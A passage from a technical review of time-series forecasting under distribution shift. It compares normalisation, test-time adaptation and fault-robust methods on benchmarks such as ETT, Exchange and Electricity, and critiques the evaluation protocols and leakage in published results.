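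The largest gains are on Exchange, where the only calendar information APT uses is the day of the week. A weekday carries almost no information about a currency's value months later. SparseTSF is linear, so APT can add only an offset, yet its error falls by 19 percent. The extra offset or the changed training procedure is a more plausible cause than the calendar. Repeating the experiment with shuffled weekday labels would test whether the calendar information contributes to the gain.

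The choice of labels matters, however. When *APT* added the day of the month, which should carry little information, iTransformer's MSE at a horizon of 336 rose from 0.478 to 0.599 on ETTh1 and from 0.445 to 0.743 on Exchange. An operator therefore has to know in advance which parts of the calendar affect the series.

### ShifTS: first the level, then the relation

The corrections so far mainly address changes in level and scale. ShifTS, the method in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, is also designed to handle conditional shift, which the paper defines as a change in how the target series relates to other series recorded alongside it. ShifTS uses these other series to help forecast the target. For example, it can use an electrical transformer's load measures to help forecast its oil temperature.

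Its premise is that part of the apparent instability comes from missing information. Cold weather next week may drive next week's flu cases, but a forecaster sees only last week's weather. During training, the future values of the companion series are available, and ShifTS uses them to decide what the network should learn to predict:

1. It normalises all series with RevIN.
2. It joins the past and future of each companion series and cuts the result into L + 1 overlapping slices of length H.
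3. It learns one weight per slice, the same for all training windows, drops the weights below average and rescales the rest. With four slices and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the average is 0.25, so the first two remain, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375.
4. The weighted sum of the slices forms a surrogate series. The backbone learns to predict both this surrogate and the target from past values alone.
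5. A small network turns the predicted surrogate into a correction, adds it to the target forecast, and RevIN restores the scale.

Because the weights are the same for every window, they are larger for slices whose link to the target holds throughout the training period. The normalisation has to come first, because otherwise a change of scale would look like a conditional shift and the search for stable relations would reject a useful one. For example, if each degree of cold adds 5 kilowatts to a district's demand and the district then doubles in size, each degree adds 10, so the relation between temperature and demand changes in raw units. Dividing demand by its spread, which has also doubled, restores the original relation.

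The comparison with other methods supports this order. All scores are averages over four horizons for Crossformer, which does not normalise its windows. IRM is a general method for finding relations that hold across environments, which here are consecutive segments of the training data.

| Correction | ILI | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
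| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| Non-stationary Transformers | 0.781 | 0.484 | 0.086 | 0.203 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

IRM alone reduces error far less than RevIN alone, and adding it to RevIN changes almost nothing. RevIN alone accounts for 95 to 99 percent of ShifTS's improvement over the uncorrected model. The rest of ShifTS lowers RevIN's error by 18 percent on ILI, 11 percent on ETTh1, 5 percent on ETTh2 and 1 percent on Exchange. On Exchange, SAN beats ShifTS, and replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowers the average error from 0.470 to 0.407. Handling the level better therefore helps more on that dataset than handling the relation between series.

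The ablation covers three backbones on Exchange at a horizon of 96. Using both parts gives the lowest error for each backbone, and either part alone improves on the base model. Normalisation brings the larger gain for Crossformer, while the surrogate series helps PatchTST and iTransformer more. But PatchTST and iTransformer already normalise their windows, so their "normalisation only" version replaces one form of normalisation with a very similar one. Only the Crossformer result shows what happens without normalisation. No version applies the two corrections in the opposite order.

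ShifTS also improves stronger backbones. It reduces iTransformer's MSE by an average of 14 percent on ILI, 15 percent on Exchange and about 5 percent on the ETT datasets. The gains are larger on datasets where future values of the companion series share more information with future values of the target, as the premise implies.

Once trained, ShifTS computes its forecast from the look-back window alone. If the same window is followed by different values before and after a conditional shift, ShifTS gives the same forecast both times. Its training can favour relations that were stable in the training data, but the trained model cannot detect when one of them no longer holds.

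### Can the past predict the future's statistics?

Dish-TS and SAN depend on the horizon's statistics being predictable from the input window. Berthelier and colleagues found that a fixed correction fails on real data because the gap between the window's mean and the horizon's mean keeps changing. A network might still predict that gap from the window.

How much a separate predictor of statistics can gain depends on the process. In a random walk, which is a fair approximation for exchange rates, each value equals the previous one plus an independent step. With steps of variance 1 and L = H = 96, the squared difference between the horizon's mean and the window's mean is 64 on average. Predicting the horizon's mean from the window's last value instead lowers this average to 32.5. No function of the past can lower it further, because the remaining error comes from future steps. A backbone with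 RevIN can also learn to start from the last value, so a separate predictor helps only where the backbone has not learned to do so.

With strongly periodic data, by contrast, these methods have little to correct if the window and the horizon both cover whole weeks, because the means of the two are then usually close. That may be why the corrections differ so little on Electricity with the better backbones.

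None of these methods can predict an abrupt change that starts after the window ends, such as the yuan's revaluation in the Exchange data. China held the yuan at about 8.28 to the dollar for roughly a decade, so many of the repeated readings that *APT* counts as missing values, 33 percent of the Chinese series, are probably genuine. On 21 July 2005 China ended the peg and revalued the currency by about 2 percent. A window from the preceding weeks shows an almost constant rate with a standard deviation near zero. A predictor given only such windows will forecast a nearly unchanged rate, and the weekday does not help it predict the revaluation.

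Calendar labels can help with changes that follow a schedule if they encode that schedule. APT's labels distinguish Saturdays from Mondays, but not a public holiday from an ordinary Thursday or a factory's August shutdown from July. A month label could capture the shutdown, but a two-year record such as ETT gives a model at most two examples of each month to learn from.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeAPN*, argue that methods based on means and variances assume smooth change and miss rapid shifts. Their method also predicts changes in phase, the position of a series within its cycle, and accounts for sudden changes in amplitude. They report lower errors than earlier reversible normalisation methods on seven datasets. But the method bases its predictions on the look-back window, so it can project a change that has already begun but cannot predict one that shows no sign in that window.

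Even after a change has begun, such as the building's jump from 100 to 160 kilowatts, it is unclear whether it will last. When such a jump appears in the last daily slice, SAN's predictor will follow whichever outcome was more common in training, a lasting change or a return to the old level. A correction that stays fixed after training can take the next few days' values as inputs, but it can't learn from them.

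## Updating the forecaster as true values arrive

In forecasting, the true values become known as time passes, whereas an image classifier in use rarely receives correct labels because somebody would have to supply them by hand. The first 24 values of a 96-hour forecast can be checked after one day, and all of them after four. A program can compute the error on the values known so far and use it to adjust the forecaster.

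Online training uses such errors to keep updating the whole network. Test-time adaptation freezes the trained network and adjusts only small modules around it, so a few unusual days cannot overwrite what the network learned from years of data. SOLID, the method in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* (2023), retrains only the network's last layer before each forecast, using earlier windows that resemble the current one and whose true values have all arrived. Adjusting this layer alone gave better forecasts because it reduced overfitting.

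### Information leakage in online training

Many experiments on online training ignored the delay. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) traces the practice to the set-up of FSNet (2023), where the network trains on the complete target of each forecast before it makes the next one. With hourly data and H = 96, the network would train at 1 p.m. on all 96 target values of its noon forecast, although 95 of them still lie in the future. Its 1 p.m. forecast has to predict those same 95 values.

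Act-Now (2024) and DSOF (2025) removed this leak. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes both as combining a slow update on complete targets with a fast update on recent data. Act-Now's fast update fills in the missing part of a target with estimates. PROCEED compares the current window with the latest one whose target is complete and uses the difference to adjust the network's weights.

The leak can reverse a conclusion. On ETTh2, Fentazi and colleagues compared three simple correction methods with a baseline that repeats the last value. All three beat this baseline when they could train on each target one step later, but none did when they had to wait until the target was complete. Across their experiments, the leak inflated the gains of simple methods by up to 110 percent.

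### How TAFAS works

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced TAFAS, the first test-time adaptation method designed for forecasting. (They are not the group behind RevIN.) With hourly data, a daily cycle and a look-back window of 96, it works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform of the window finds the strongest cycle, and the program sets p to its length, here 24 hours.
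2. The program collects p + 1 = 25 consecutive windows into a batch.
3. An input module changes each series x in a window to x + tanh(α) · (Wx + b), and the frozen network forecasts from the result. An output module corrects the forecast in the same way. W and b start at zero, so at first the modules change nothing.
4. After 24 hours, the program computes the squared error on the first 24 values of the oldest forecast in the batch. It adds the squared error on the most recent earlier batch whose targets are complete, and adjusts α, W and b to reduce the sum.
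5. It forecasts again from all 25 windows. Values for hours that have already passed stay as they were, and the new forecast replaces the rest.

The partly revealed target in step 4 lets the modules react after a day instead of four. These are some of the test MSEs that Kim and colleagues report:

| Backbone | Test set | Horizon | Frozen | With TAFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | ETTh1 | 96 | 0.444 | 0.438 |
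| iTransformer | ETTh1 | 720 | 0.786 | 0.704 |
| DLinear | ETTm1 | 96 | 0.371 | 0.351 |
| DLinear | ETTm1 | 720 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| PatchTST | ETTh2 | 96 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| PatchTST | ETTh2 | 720 | 0.416 | 0.396 |

The gains are mostly larger at long horizons, and range here from under 1 percent to 10 percent.

### What PETSA, DynaTTA and COSA change

TAFAS has a separate matrix W for each series. On ETT data with a horizon of 720, it has to fit 3.7 million parameters to a few days of new data. PETSA, introduced in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025), builds each matrix from two much thinner ones and needs 33 times fewer parameters. It also replaces squared error with a Huber loss plus terms that compare the frequencies and local statistics of forecast and target. PETSA has the best score 127 times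 and TAFAS 88 times, with ties counting for both. The margins are small. For iTransformer on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, for example, TAFAS lowers the MSE from 0.702 to 0.663 and PETSA to 0.659.

DynaTTA, from *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, adapts the forecaster faster when it estimates that the data has shifted further. It bases this estimate on recent forecast errors and changes in the network's internal representation.

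*COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) drops the input module and uses a single gated module to correct the frozen network's forecast directly, with recently observed values as context. *STEPS* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for COSA than for PETSA. On ETTh1, the two versions of COSA lower DLinear's MSE by 5 and 7 percent, and PETSA lowers it by 2 percent. On Exchange, the reductions are 32 and 25 percent for COSA and 5 percent for PETSA.

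Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DBCM*, question the use of a separate module for each series. They found that forecast errors tend to move together across series. On six datasets, 30 percent of the possible directions of joint movement account for about 93 percent of the variation in the errors. Their method therefore learns one correction for all series and a small extra one for each.

### Forecasting again or forecasting from newer data

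Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, dispute how these methods use and score newly revealed values. An example with a six-hour horizon and batches of three windows illustrates both objections. In the table, "in" marks an hour already in the look-back window, and F marks an hour to forecast.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
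|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, window ends at hour 0 | F | F | F | F | F | F | | | |
| Batch 1, window ends at hour 1 | in | F | F | F | F | F | F | | |
| Batch 1, window ends at hour 2 | in | in | F | F | F | F | F | F | |
| Batch 2, window ends at hour 3 | in | in | in | F | F | F | F | F | F |

At hour 2, TAFAS compares the oldest forecast with the true values for hours 1 and 2, updates its modules and replaces the forecast for hours 3 to 6. The frozen baseline issued all six of its values at hour 0, so TAFAS has two more hours of data than the baseline it is compared with. But by hour 2, the third window also includes those two readings, and an ordinary forecast from that window also covers hours 3 to 6.

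Wang and colleagues compared the adapted forecast from the oldest window in a batch with the ordinary forecast from the newest, using only the hours that both cover. The ordinary forecast had a lower error in most of the settings they show, across several datasets, horizons and backbones. Many windows in the middle of the batch also matched the adapted forecast. The usual batch had 97 windows, so the newest window included 96 readings taken after the oldest one ended. With batches of 25, the advantage was smaller, but newer windows generally still did as well as the adapted forecast or better.

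The update can still be useful, because a program can adjust the modules and then forecast from the newest window. But part of TAFAS's reported gain comes from revising old forecasts that an operator would have replaced anyway. Jeon and colleagues continue the practice of scoring revised forecasts.

### Targets that overlap the next forecast

The other objection concerns COSA. In Wang and colleagues' description, COSA forecasts a batch, then updates its module on that batch's complete targets before forecasting the next. In the example, the targets of batch 1 run from hour 1 to hour 8. The first forecast of batch 2 is made at hour 3, so the update has already used values from hours 4 to 8, which are not yet available and are five of the six values the forecast has to predict.

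Wang and colleagues therefore allow updates only on batches whose targets are all known. Batch 1 is complete at hour 8. New batches start every three hours, so the batch that starts from hour 9 is the first whose forecasts can benefit from an update on batch 1. In general, a batch of B windows becomes usable H + B − 1 steps after its first window ends. With a horizon H of 720 hours and 97 windows, the wait is 34 days. They concede that their rule is strict, since some windows in a batch have complete targets earlier.

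Wang and colleagues did not run COSA under this rule because adapting it would have required too many design choices of their own. Fentazi and colleagues, by contrast, describe COSA's protocol as free of leakage. Whether it is depends on exactly when the program performs each update. One result supports Wang and colleagues. On Exchange at a horizon of 720, Liu and colleagues list an MSE of 0.887 for DLinear alone and 0.349 for one version of COSA, a reduction of 61 percent. Wang and colleagues leave this setting out because no batch of targets is complete before the test data ends, so the reduction can hardly come from complete targets.

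### Results with complete targets only

Wang and colleagues also propose a method called FAC. It takes the Fourier transform of each window, multiplies every frequency by a learned number, adds a second learned number, and transforms the result back into a correction. Another module does the same to the forecast. This lets FAC change the strength and timing of one cycle without changing the others. On ETT data with a horizon of 720, FAC has about 11,500 trainable parameters, a tenth as many as PETSA. It does not always run faster than TAFAS.

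The table shows how much each method reduces MSE compared with the frozen network, averaged over five backbones, when all methods may learn only from complete targets. The ETTh1 and ETTh2 rows also average over four horizons.

| Test set | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, horizons 96 to 720 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| ETTh2, horizons 96 to 720 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| ETTm1, horizon 96 | 4.5% | 3.9% | 8.0% |
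| Exchange, horizon 336 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |

All three methods still help, but only modestly. TAFAS outperforms PETSA, the reverse of what Medeiros and colleagues found. On the two hourly ETT datasets, TAFAS has the lower error in 32 of 40 settings and PETSA in 7. FAC's results vary with the backbone. For PatchTST on ETTm1 at a horizon of 96, FAC lowers the MSE from 0.404 to 0.353, while TAFAS reaches 0.383. For the same backbone on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, FAC barely lowers the MSE (0.711 to 0.710), while TAFAS reaches 0.681.

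Partly revealed targets, TAFAS's main innovation, matter little in most settings. For DLinear on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96, the MSE is 0.462 with or without them, and on ETTh2 at 720 steps it is slightly lower without them (0.383 against 0.387). They help more on Exchange at 336 steps, where the original TAFAS lowers the MSE of the FreTS backbone from 0.324 to 0.295, while the version restricted to complete targets lowers it only to 0.318. Early correction helps more there because exchange rates rarely return to an old level quickly.

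### Longer delays and simpler correctors

Readings also need time to pass through meters, checks and databases. Fentazi and colleagues added this delay to the published code of TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA. They ran all four on PatchTST, using 25 percent of each series for training and 70 percent as the test stream.

With the shortest possible delay, all four methods forecast ETTm1 better than the frozen network did. On ETTh2, Weather, Electricity and Traffic, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent, and on each of these datasets at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse. (DynaTTA was too slow to run on Traffic.) With longer delays on ETTh2, every method that had a measurable effect made the forecasts worse.

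These results are less favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, perhaps partly because Fentazi and colleagues forecast only 24 steps ahead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TAFAS's average gain on ETTh2 grows from 0.7 percent at a horizon of 96 steps to 6.7 percent at 720, so a very small gain at 24 steps fits that trend.

Fentazi and colleagues also tested a much simpler alternative. For each series and forecast step, it fits a linear correction to the network's forecast, using that forecast, a constant, the last reading and the reading one season earlier as inputs. It updates the fit by recursive least squares, a standard formula that needs no learning rate. Six such corrections run in parallel, each discounting old data at a different rate, and the final forecast is the median of their outputs and the uncorrected forecast.

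On ETTm1, this beat three of the four published methods at every delay. The fourth, DynaTTA, beat it only at the shortest delay and used about 2,500 times as much computation per update. A linear corrector modelled on ELF, another published method, beat all four.

Using the median matters because the true values arrive late. Choosing whichever correction had the lowest error so far gave DLinear an MSE of 2.75 on ETTh2, compared with 1.17 for the median and 1.29 without correction. When a correction starts to fail, the errors that show it can be unavailable for up to the full delay, and the program keeps using the correction in the meantime.

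### Foundation models in use

Foundation models are used on data that their developers never saw, so they seem well suited to adaptation during use. Kim and colleagues attached TAFAS to Chronos and report error reductions of up to 45 percent on new data. ELF leaves the foundation model frozen, trains a small linear forecaster beside it as data arrives, and continually adjusts the weight given to each.

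Large gains of this kind can occur without tracking changes in the data. *MORA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a correction once on past data and never updated it. On three foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, the correction lowered the MSE by an average of 24.0 percent with 96 input values and 6.9 percent with 512. Much of the error with short inputs is therefore a lasting mismatch that a fixed correction can remove. Tests of adaptation during use should compare it with such a correction.

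Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, list DynaTTA among the methods that nobody has yet evaluated on foundation models. They also warn that after a model is updated, its prediction intervals may contain the true value less often than they should, with no visible sign of the problem. This can happen because operators often set the width of the intervals from the model's past errors, and the updated model makes different errors.

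### Updating without targets

Some methods avoid the delay by learning from inputs alone. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them on a small convolutional network with batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using means and variances recorded in training. The milder method recomputes these statistics from recent windows. The more aggressive one uses gradient steps to change the layers' learned scales and offsets. Because there are no targets, the steps are chosen to keep forecasts the same when the input is slightly altered.

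On ETTh1 with artificial shifts, the gradient updates reduced errors when the mean and variance drifted slowly. The milder method failed when the periodic pattern switched suddenly, with errors far larger than those from always predicting the mean. Wu and colleagues give figures for only one method per type of shift, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

They also predicted whether two US stock funds (SPY and QQQ) and the euro against the dollar would rise or fall the next day. The table gives the share of correct predictions from 2020 to 2025.

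| Method | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Recomputed statistics | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Gradient updates | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.516 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that recomputing the statistics is a safe default and that gradient updates can do harm. Their tests on daily forecast losses support this for both funds, QQQ and SPY: recomputing the statistics was significantly better than no adaptation, and gradient updates were significantly worse. The accuracy figures show the same order for QQQ but the reverse for SPY. For the euro, they report that recomputing the statistics significantly improved the forecasts, but under their sign convention the test statistic indicates that it made them worse.

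A plausible reason the gradient updates do harm in this task is that they also reward confident predictions, correct or not, and daily price moves are close to a coin toss.

### How one false value spreads

Updates on revealed targets have a different weakness, because a revealed value can be false. Suppose the data is scaled, the frozen forecast is exact, and the adapter is a single offset added to every step of the forecast. If one of 24 revealed values is off by 50, the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to the offset is 2 × 50/24 ≈ 4.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the offset by 0.42, which makes every remaining hour of the forecast wrong by that amount. Each later update on clean data removes a fifth of the offset, so about a tenth remains after ten updates, or ten days at one update a day. In TAFAS, the false value also enters the loss again with the complete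 targets that contain it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a DLinear backbone with a horizon of 96, replacing between 1 and 20 percent of the revealed values with outliers of six standard deviations. On average across five datasets and all outlier shares, the error grew by 34 percent for TAFAS, 48 percent for PETSA and 68 percent for COSA. The frozen network was unaffected because the inputs stayed clean.

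Surprisingly, PETSA suffered more than TAFAS, which uses squared error, even though with PETSA's Huber threshold of 0.5 the offset in the example would move by only 0.002. A robust loss was evidently not enough, at least in combination with PETSA's other loss terms. However, Liu and colleagues ran all methods through a common interface, so the published versions may behave differently. In another of their tests, TAFAS and COSA had nearly identical errors on most datasets, which is unlikely for such different designs.

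In that test, each method received only three true values. On ETTh1, TAFAS raised the error by 30 percent over the next 24 hours and by 32 percent over the last 24 hours of the horizon. On Exchange, it lowered the error by 19 and 10 percent, respectively. Three hourly readings from an electrical transformer are of little use for predicting the coming days, whereas three daily exchange rates provide most of the available information about the new level.

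Liu and colleagues' method, STEPS, makes no gradient updates once deployed. It corrects the forecast by extending the errors on the revealed values smoothly over the rest of the horizon and adding a pattern learned from past errors, and it caps the size of the total correction. Contamination increased its error less than it did for any other adaptive method tested, and removing the cap made STEPS more vulnerable. On clean data, the cap raised the average MSE by only about 1 percent, from 0.266 to 0.269.

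Wu and colleagues instead skip the gradient steps and recompute only the statistics when the network's predictions are unusually uncertain. They also penalise large changes from one day to the next. They report that the skipping rule prevents many harmful updates, though they did not test it with false readings. Fentazi and colleagues use the median of several corrections, which protects against a few very wrong ones but not against a false value that shifts most of them in the same direction.

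All these safeguards also slow the response to a real change. In the example of the building, the load jumps from 100 to 160 kilowatts. If a frozen network keeps predicting 100 and the correction is capped at 20, the forecast will stay at least 40 kilowatts too low, however many true values arrive, until someone retrains the network or raises the cap.

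## Faulty inputs at forecasting time

A false reading does not change the weights of a frozen network, but it still affects the network's forecasts. An operator can try to repair the input window before each forecast or train the network in advance to handle disturbed inputs.

### Replacing a suspicious last reading

Cheng and colleagues designed RobustTSF to repair faulty inputs. At forecasting time, it fits a trend to the look-back window, as it does in training. If the last reading is 0.3 or more from the trend, RobustTSF replaces it with the trend's last value. It leaves all earlier readings unchanged, because false values there did little harm in the experiment on fault positions.

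The test used the Electricity dataset with anomalies in 1 or 5 percent of the test inputs. The targets were clean. The table gives the MAE of the best epoch.

| Method | Constant, 1% | Constant, 5% | Missing, 1% | Missing, 5% | Gaussian, 1% | Gaussian, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE training | 0.211 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.387 | 0.212 | 0.275 |
| MAE training | 0.192 | 0.253 | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.258 |
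| Detect, replace, retrain | 0.190 | 0.232 | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.191 | 0.255 |
| Small-loss selection | 0.207 | 0.235 | 0.208 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.236 |
| RobustTSF with repair | 0.174 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.302 | 0.178 | 0.190 |

With 5 percent Gaussian anomalies, RobustTSF has a 26 percent lower error than plain MAE training, but the gain is under 4 percent with 5 percent missing values. Only RobustTSF had the repair step, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from repair rather than training.

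The published settings also make it doubtful that the repair ever takes place. A trend that ends at the last reading needs only one bend to reach it, so with λ at 0.3 the trend passes exactly through that reading, however wrong that reading is. The deviation is then zero, and the program replaces nothing. The good Gaussian result must therefore come from the training method alone, from a λ above 1, or from a trend fitted to later readings as well, which an operator would not yet have.

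A repair rule that did work would also replace the first reading after a real jump.

### Training on surges that end and surges that continue

Co-TSFA, the method of Ekstrand and colleagues, prepares the network during training. Its artificial surges follow a curve fitted to a real event:

a(t) = A · t · exp(−B · tᶜ)/Z

Here t counts the steps since the surge began. With the average settings, the curve peaks after about four steps, roughly doubling the level of the series, and has almost vanished after 30. Some surges start in the first half of the window and leave the target unchanged. Others start in the last 5 to 15 percent of the window and continue into the target.

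The network consists of an encoder, which turns the window x into an internal representation z, and a head that turns z into a forecast. For an original pair (x, y) and an altered pair (x′, y′), the loss is

loss = forecast error + 0.1 · |D(z, z′) − D(y, y′)|.

D measures how poorly an altered item matches its original, compared with everything else in the training batch. For an item u and its altered version u′,

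D(u, u′) = −log[exp(u · u′) / Σᵥ exp(u · v)],

where v runs over the other originals and altered versions in the batch, including u′ itself. If a surge leaves the target alone, D(y, y′) is usually low, and the loss pushes the encoder to give x and x′ similar representations. If the surge changes the target, the representation should change to a similar degree.

This measure works poorly for targets near the average. On scaled data with a single series, an average target is 0. Every product u · v is then 0 and every exponential is 1, so D is the logarithm of the number of terms in the sum, whatever the altered target is. With the batch size of 128 and five altered copies that Ekstrand and colleagues use, D would be log 260, about 5.6, whether a surge ends or continues.

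The main test uses daily withdrawals from 1,323 cash machines, with 128 days of input and a 64-day forecast horizon. The table shows the MAE without and with Co-TSFA, averaged over three seeds.

| Backbone | Clean | Surge in input only | Surge continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.232 → 0.231 | 0.276 → 0.268 | 0.369 → 0.357 |
| PAttn | 0.255 → 0.258 | 0.269 → 0.274 | 0.341 → 0.324 |
| TimeXer | 0.265 → 0.265 | 0.276 → 0.275 | 0.324 → 0.321 |
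| iTransformer | 0.237 → 0.238 | 0.253 → 0.251 | 0.359 → 0.333 |
| Autoformer | 0.304 → 0.290 | 0.328 → 0.324 | 0.332 → 0.317 |
| Informer | 0.275 → 0.270 | 0.276 → 0.276 | 0.301 → 0.301 |

Co-TSFA reduces the error by up to 7 percent for surges that continue. For surges confined to the input, its effect ranges from a 3 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase, so it does little to help a network ignore a disturbance. The gains were clearer in 15 runs with iTransformer on ETTh1, where the error fell from 0.242 to 0.236 for surges confined to the input and from 0.323 to 0.293 for surges that continue. The error on clean data rose slightly, from 0.225 to 0.229.

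Simply fine-tuning TimesNet on surges that continue lowered the error on them much further, to 0.289, but more than doubled the error on clean cash-machine data, from 0.232 to 0.504. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training on a mixture of clean windows and both kinds of surge, so the benefit of the extra loss term remains uncertain.

Ekstrand and colleagues also compared Co-TSFA with RobustTSF on Traffic, with clean training data, 16 inputs and a horizon of one step. These are the test MAEs:

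| Fault in test data | RobustTSF | Co-TSFA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| surge in input only | 0.514 | 0.186 |
| surge continues | 0.865 | 0.206 |
| constant, 30% | 0.345 | 0.304 |
| missing, 30% | 0.605 | 0.481 |
| Gaussian, 10% | 0.424 | 0.512 |
| Gaussian, 30% | 0.787 | 1.065 |

RobustTSF has a lower error than Co-TSFA for Gaussian anomalies at every rate, although the paper's text describes Co-TSFA as better for all anomaly types. Constant anomalies raise both methods' errors by about 0.15 from their clean values, so Co-TSFA's advantage there comes from its better accuracy on clean data.

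Co-TSFA has a large lead on surges, but the test surges again have the same shape as those in training. They also have the same timing, with early surges ending and late ones continuing, so a network can use the start time to predict which will happen. In operation, a surge that started an hour ago may either end or continue.

### Four fault modes and 21 forecasters

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of forecasters, without any method to protect them. The 21 models include simple statistical rules, linear models, recurrent networks, Transformers and three foundation models. The data are the four ETT datasets, Electricity and Weather. Each model forecasts 96 steps from a clean 336-step window and again from a faulty copy of it, and *TS-Fault* scores both forecasts against the same recorded values.

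The faults come in four modes:

- In Mode I, a local shock, a spike, burst or brief shift appears in the window, and the program then moves or stretches it in time.
- In Mode II, broken links between variables, a shared event appears in several related series, but with false timing, strength or direction.
- In Mode III, regime change with missing data, the series changes its level, slope, seasonal pattern and noise partway through the window, and blocks of readings disappear around the change.
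- In Mode IV, cascading sensor failure, a few sensors drift, saturate, stick or lose precision. Their errors spread to other series after a delay, and those series then lose readings too.

The program places each fault in a part of the window that should matter for the forecast. It looks for change points, peaks and troughs, strong fluctuations, and stretches whose removal changes a reference model's output. There are five severities, and each combination of dataset, mode and severity has 20 pairs of windows.

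Modes I and II barely affect the forecasts. The median increase in MSE is at most 18 percent for any model, and the models rank almost the same as on clean data. The error grew at least tenfold in 884 cases, all in Mode III (537) or Mode IV (347).

The table shows some of the models. The ratio is the faulty MSE divided by the clean MSE, averaged over datasets. The last two columns give the median increase in MSE.

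| Model | Clean MSE | Faulty MSE | Ratio | Mode III | Mode IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 9% | 8% |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 | 26% | 23% |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.389 | 7.90 | 900% | 57% |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 | 15,300% | 465% |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.85 | 197 | 25,400% | 1,800% |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 272 | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.63 | 263 | 37,300% | 2,900% |
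| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 27,400% | 2,100% |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 45,800% | 4,900% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 | 69,000% | 5,800% |

N-BEATS is a multilayer perceptron, and the GRU is a recurrent network similar to the LSTM. None of the faults affects the GRU or the LSTM much, while the three foundation models have the largest errors.

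Mode I probably leaves out shocks to the last reading, where a false value did the most damage in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Repeating the last value as the forecast has a median error increase of 0 percent in this mode, so the shock cannot have changed the last reading in most windows.

### Does clean accuracy predict fragility?

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on clean data and by robustness, and found a correlation of −0.544 between the two rankings. They conclude that choosing a forecaster by its error on clean data favours the most fragile models and can be worse than choosing at random.

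Their robustness ranking uses the median percentage increase in error over all four modes. Half of the tests have almost no effect and the other half increase error enormously, so the median falls between the two groups. A model's rank then depends on how much its error increases under the worst of the harmless faults and the mildest of the severe ones. Repeating the last value ranks fourth out of 21, although its error grows 275-fold in a typical Mode III test. Moirai ranks 10th, TimesFM 18th, and iTransformer last.

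Percentages also make a model look less robust if it is accurate on clean data. On Electricity, faulty inputs multiply TimesFM's error by 2,090, but they multiply the error of repeating the last value by only 85. With faulty inputs, TimesFM's error is 214, which is 25 percent higher than the 171 from repeating the last value. Most of the gap between the ratios comes from the clean errors, which are about 0.1 for TimesFM and 2.0 for repeating the last value.

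Ranking the same 21 models by their published average faulty MSE gives a correlation of about 0.05 with the clean ranking. Clean accuracy is therefore nearly useless for predicting error under these faults, but models with low clean error do not tend to have high faulty error. N-BEATS, for example, has the lowest clean error and the fourth-lowest faulty error. The foundation models do badly by either measure, since their faulty errors are the three highest in absolute terms.

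### What the clean target rewards

The scoring in Modes III and IV always treats the change in the input as false. For the building whose meter jumps from 100 to 160 kilowatts, the correct forecast in TS-Fault would always be about 100, even though 160 would be right if a new tenant had caused the jump. The benchmark therefore partly measures how closely a model's forecasts stay to the old level.

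The rule of repeating the last value as the forecast shows how large this effect is. It has no learned weights or complicated behaviour that could break down, so it fails only because the last reading has moved, and its average errors give an estimate of how far. In Modes III and IV, the last reading is typically about 5 training standard deviations from the true future at the mildest severity and about 24 at the harshest. A simple range check would catch many readings that far out before they reached a forecaster.

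Several of the Transformers rescale each window as RevIN does, so their forecasts move with the window's level. This helps when a series settles at a new level but hurts when the shift comes from faulty inputs. PatchTST and iTransformer still do better than repeating the last value, perhaps because they also use the earlier part of the window.

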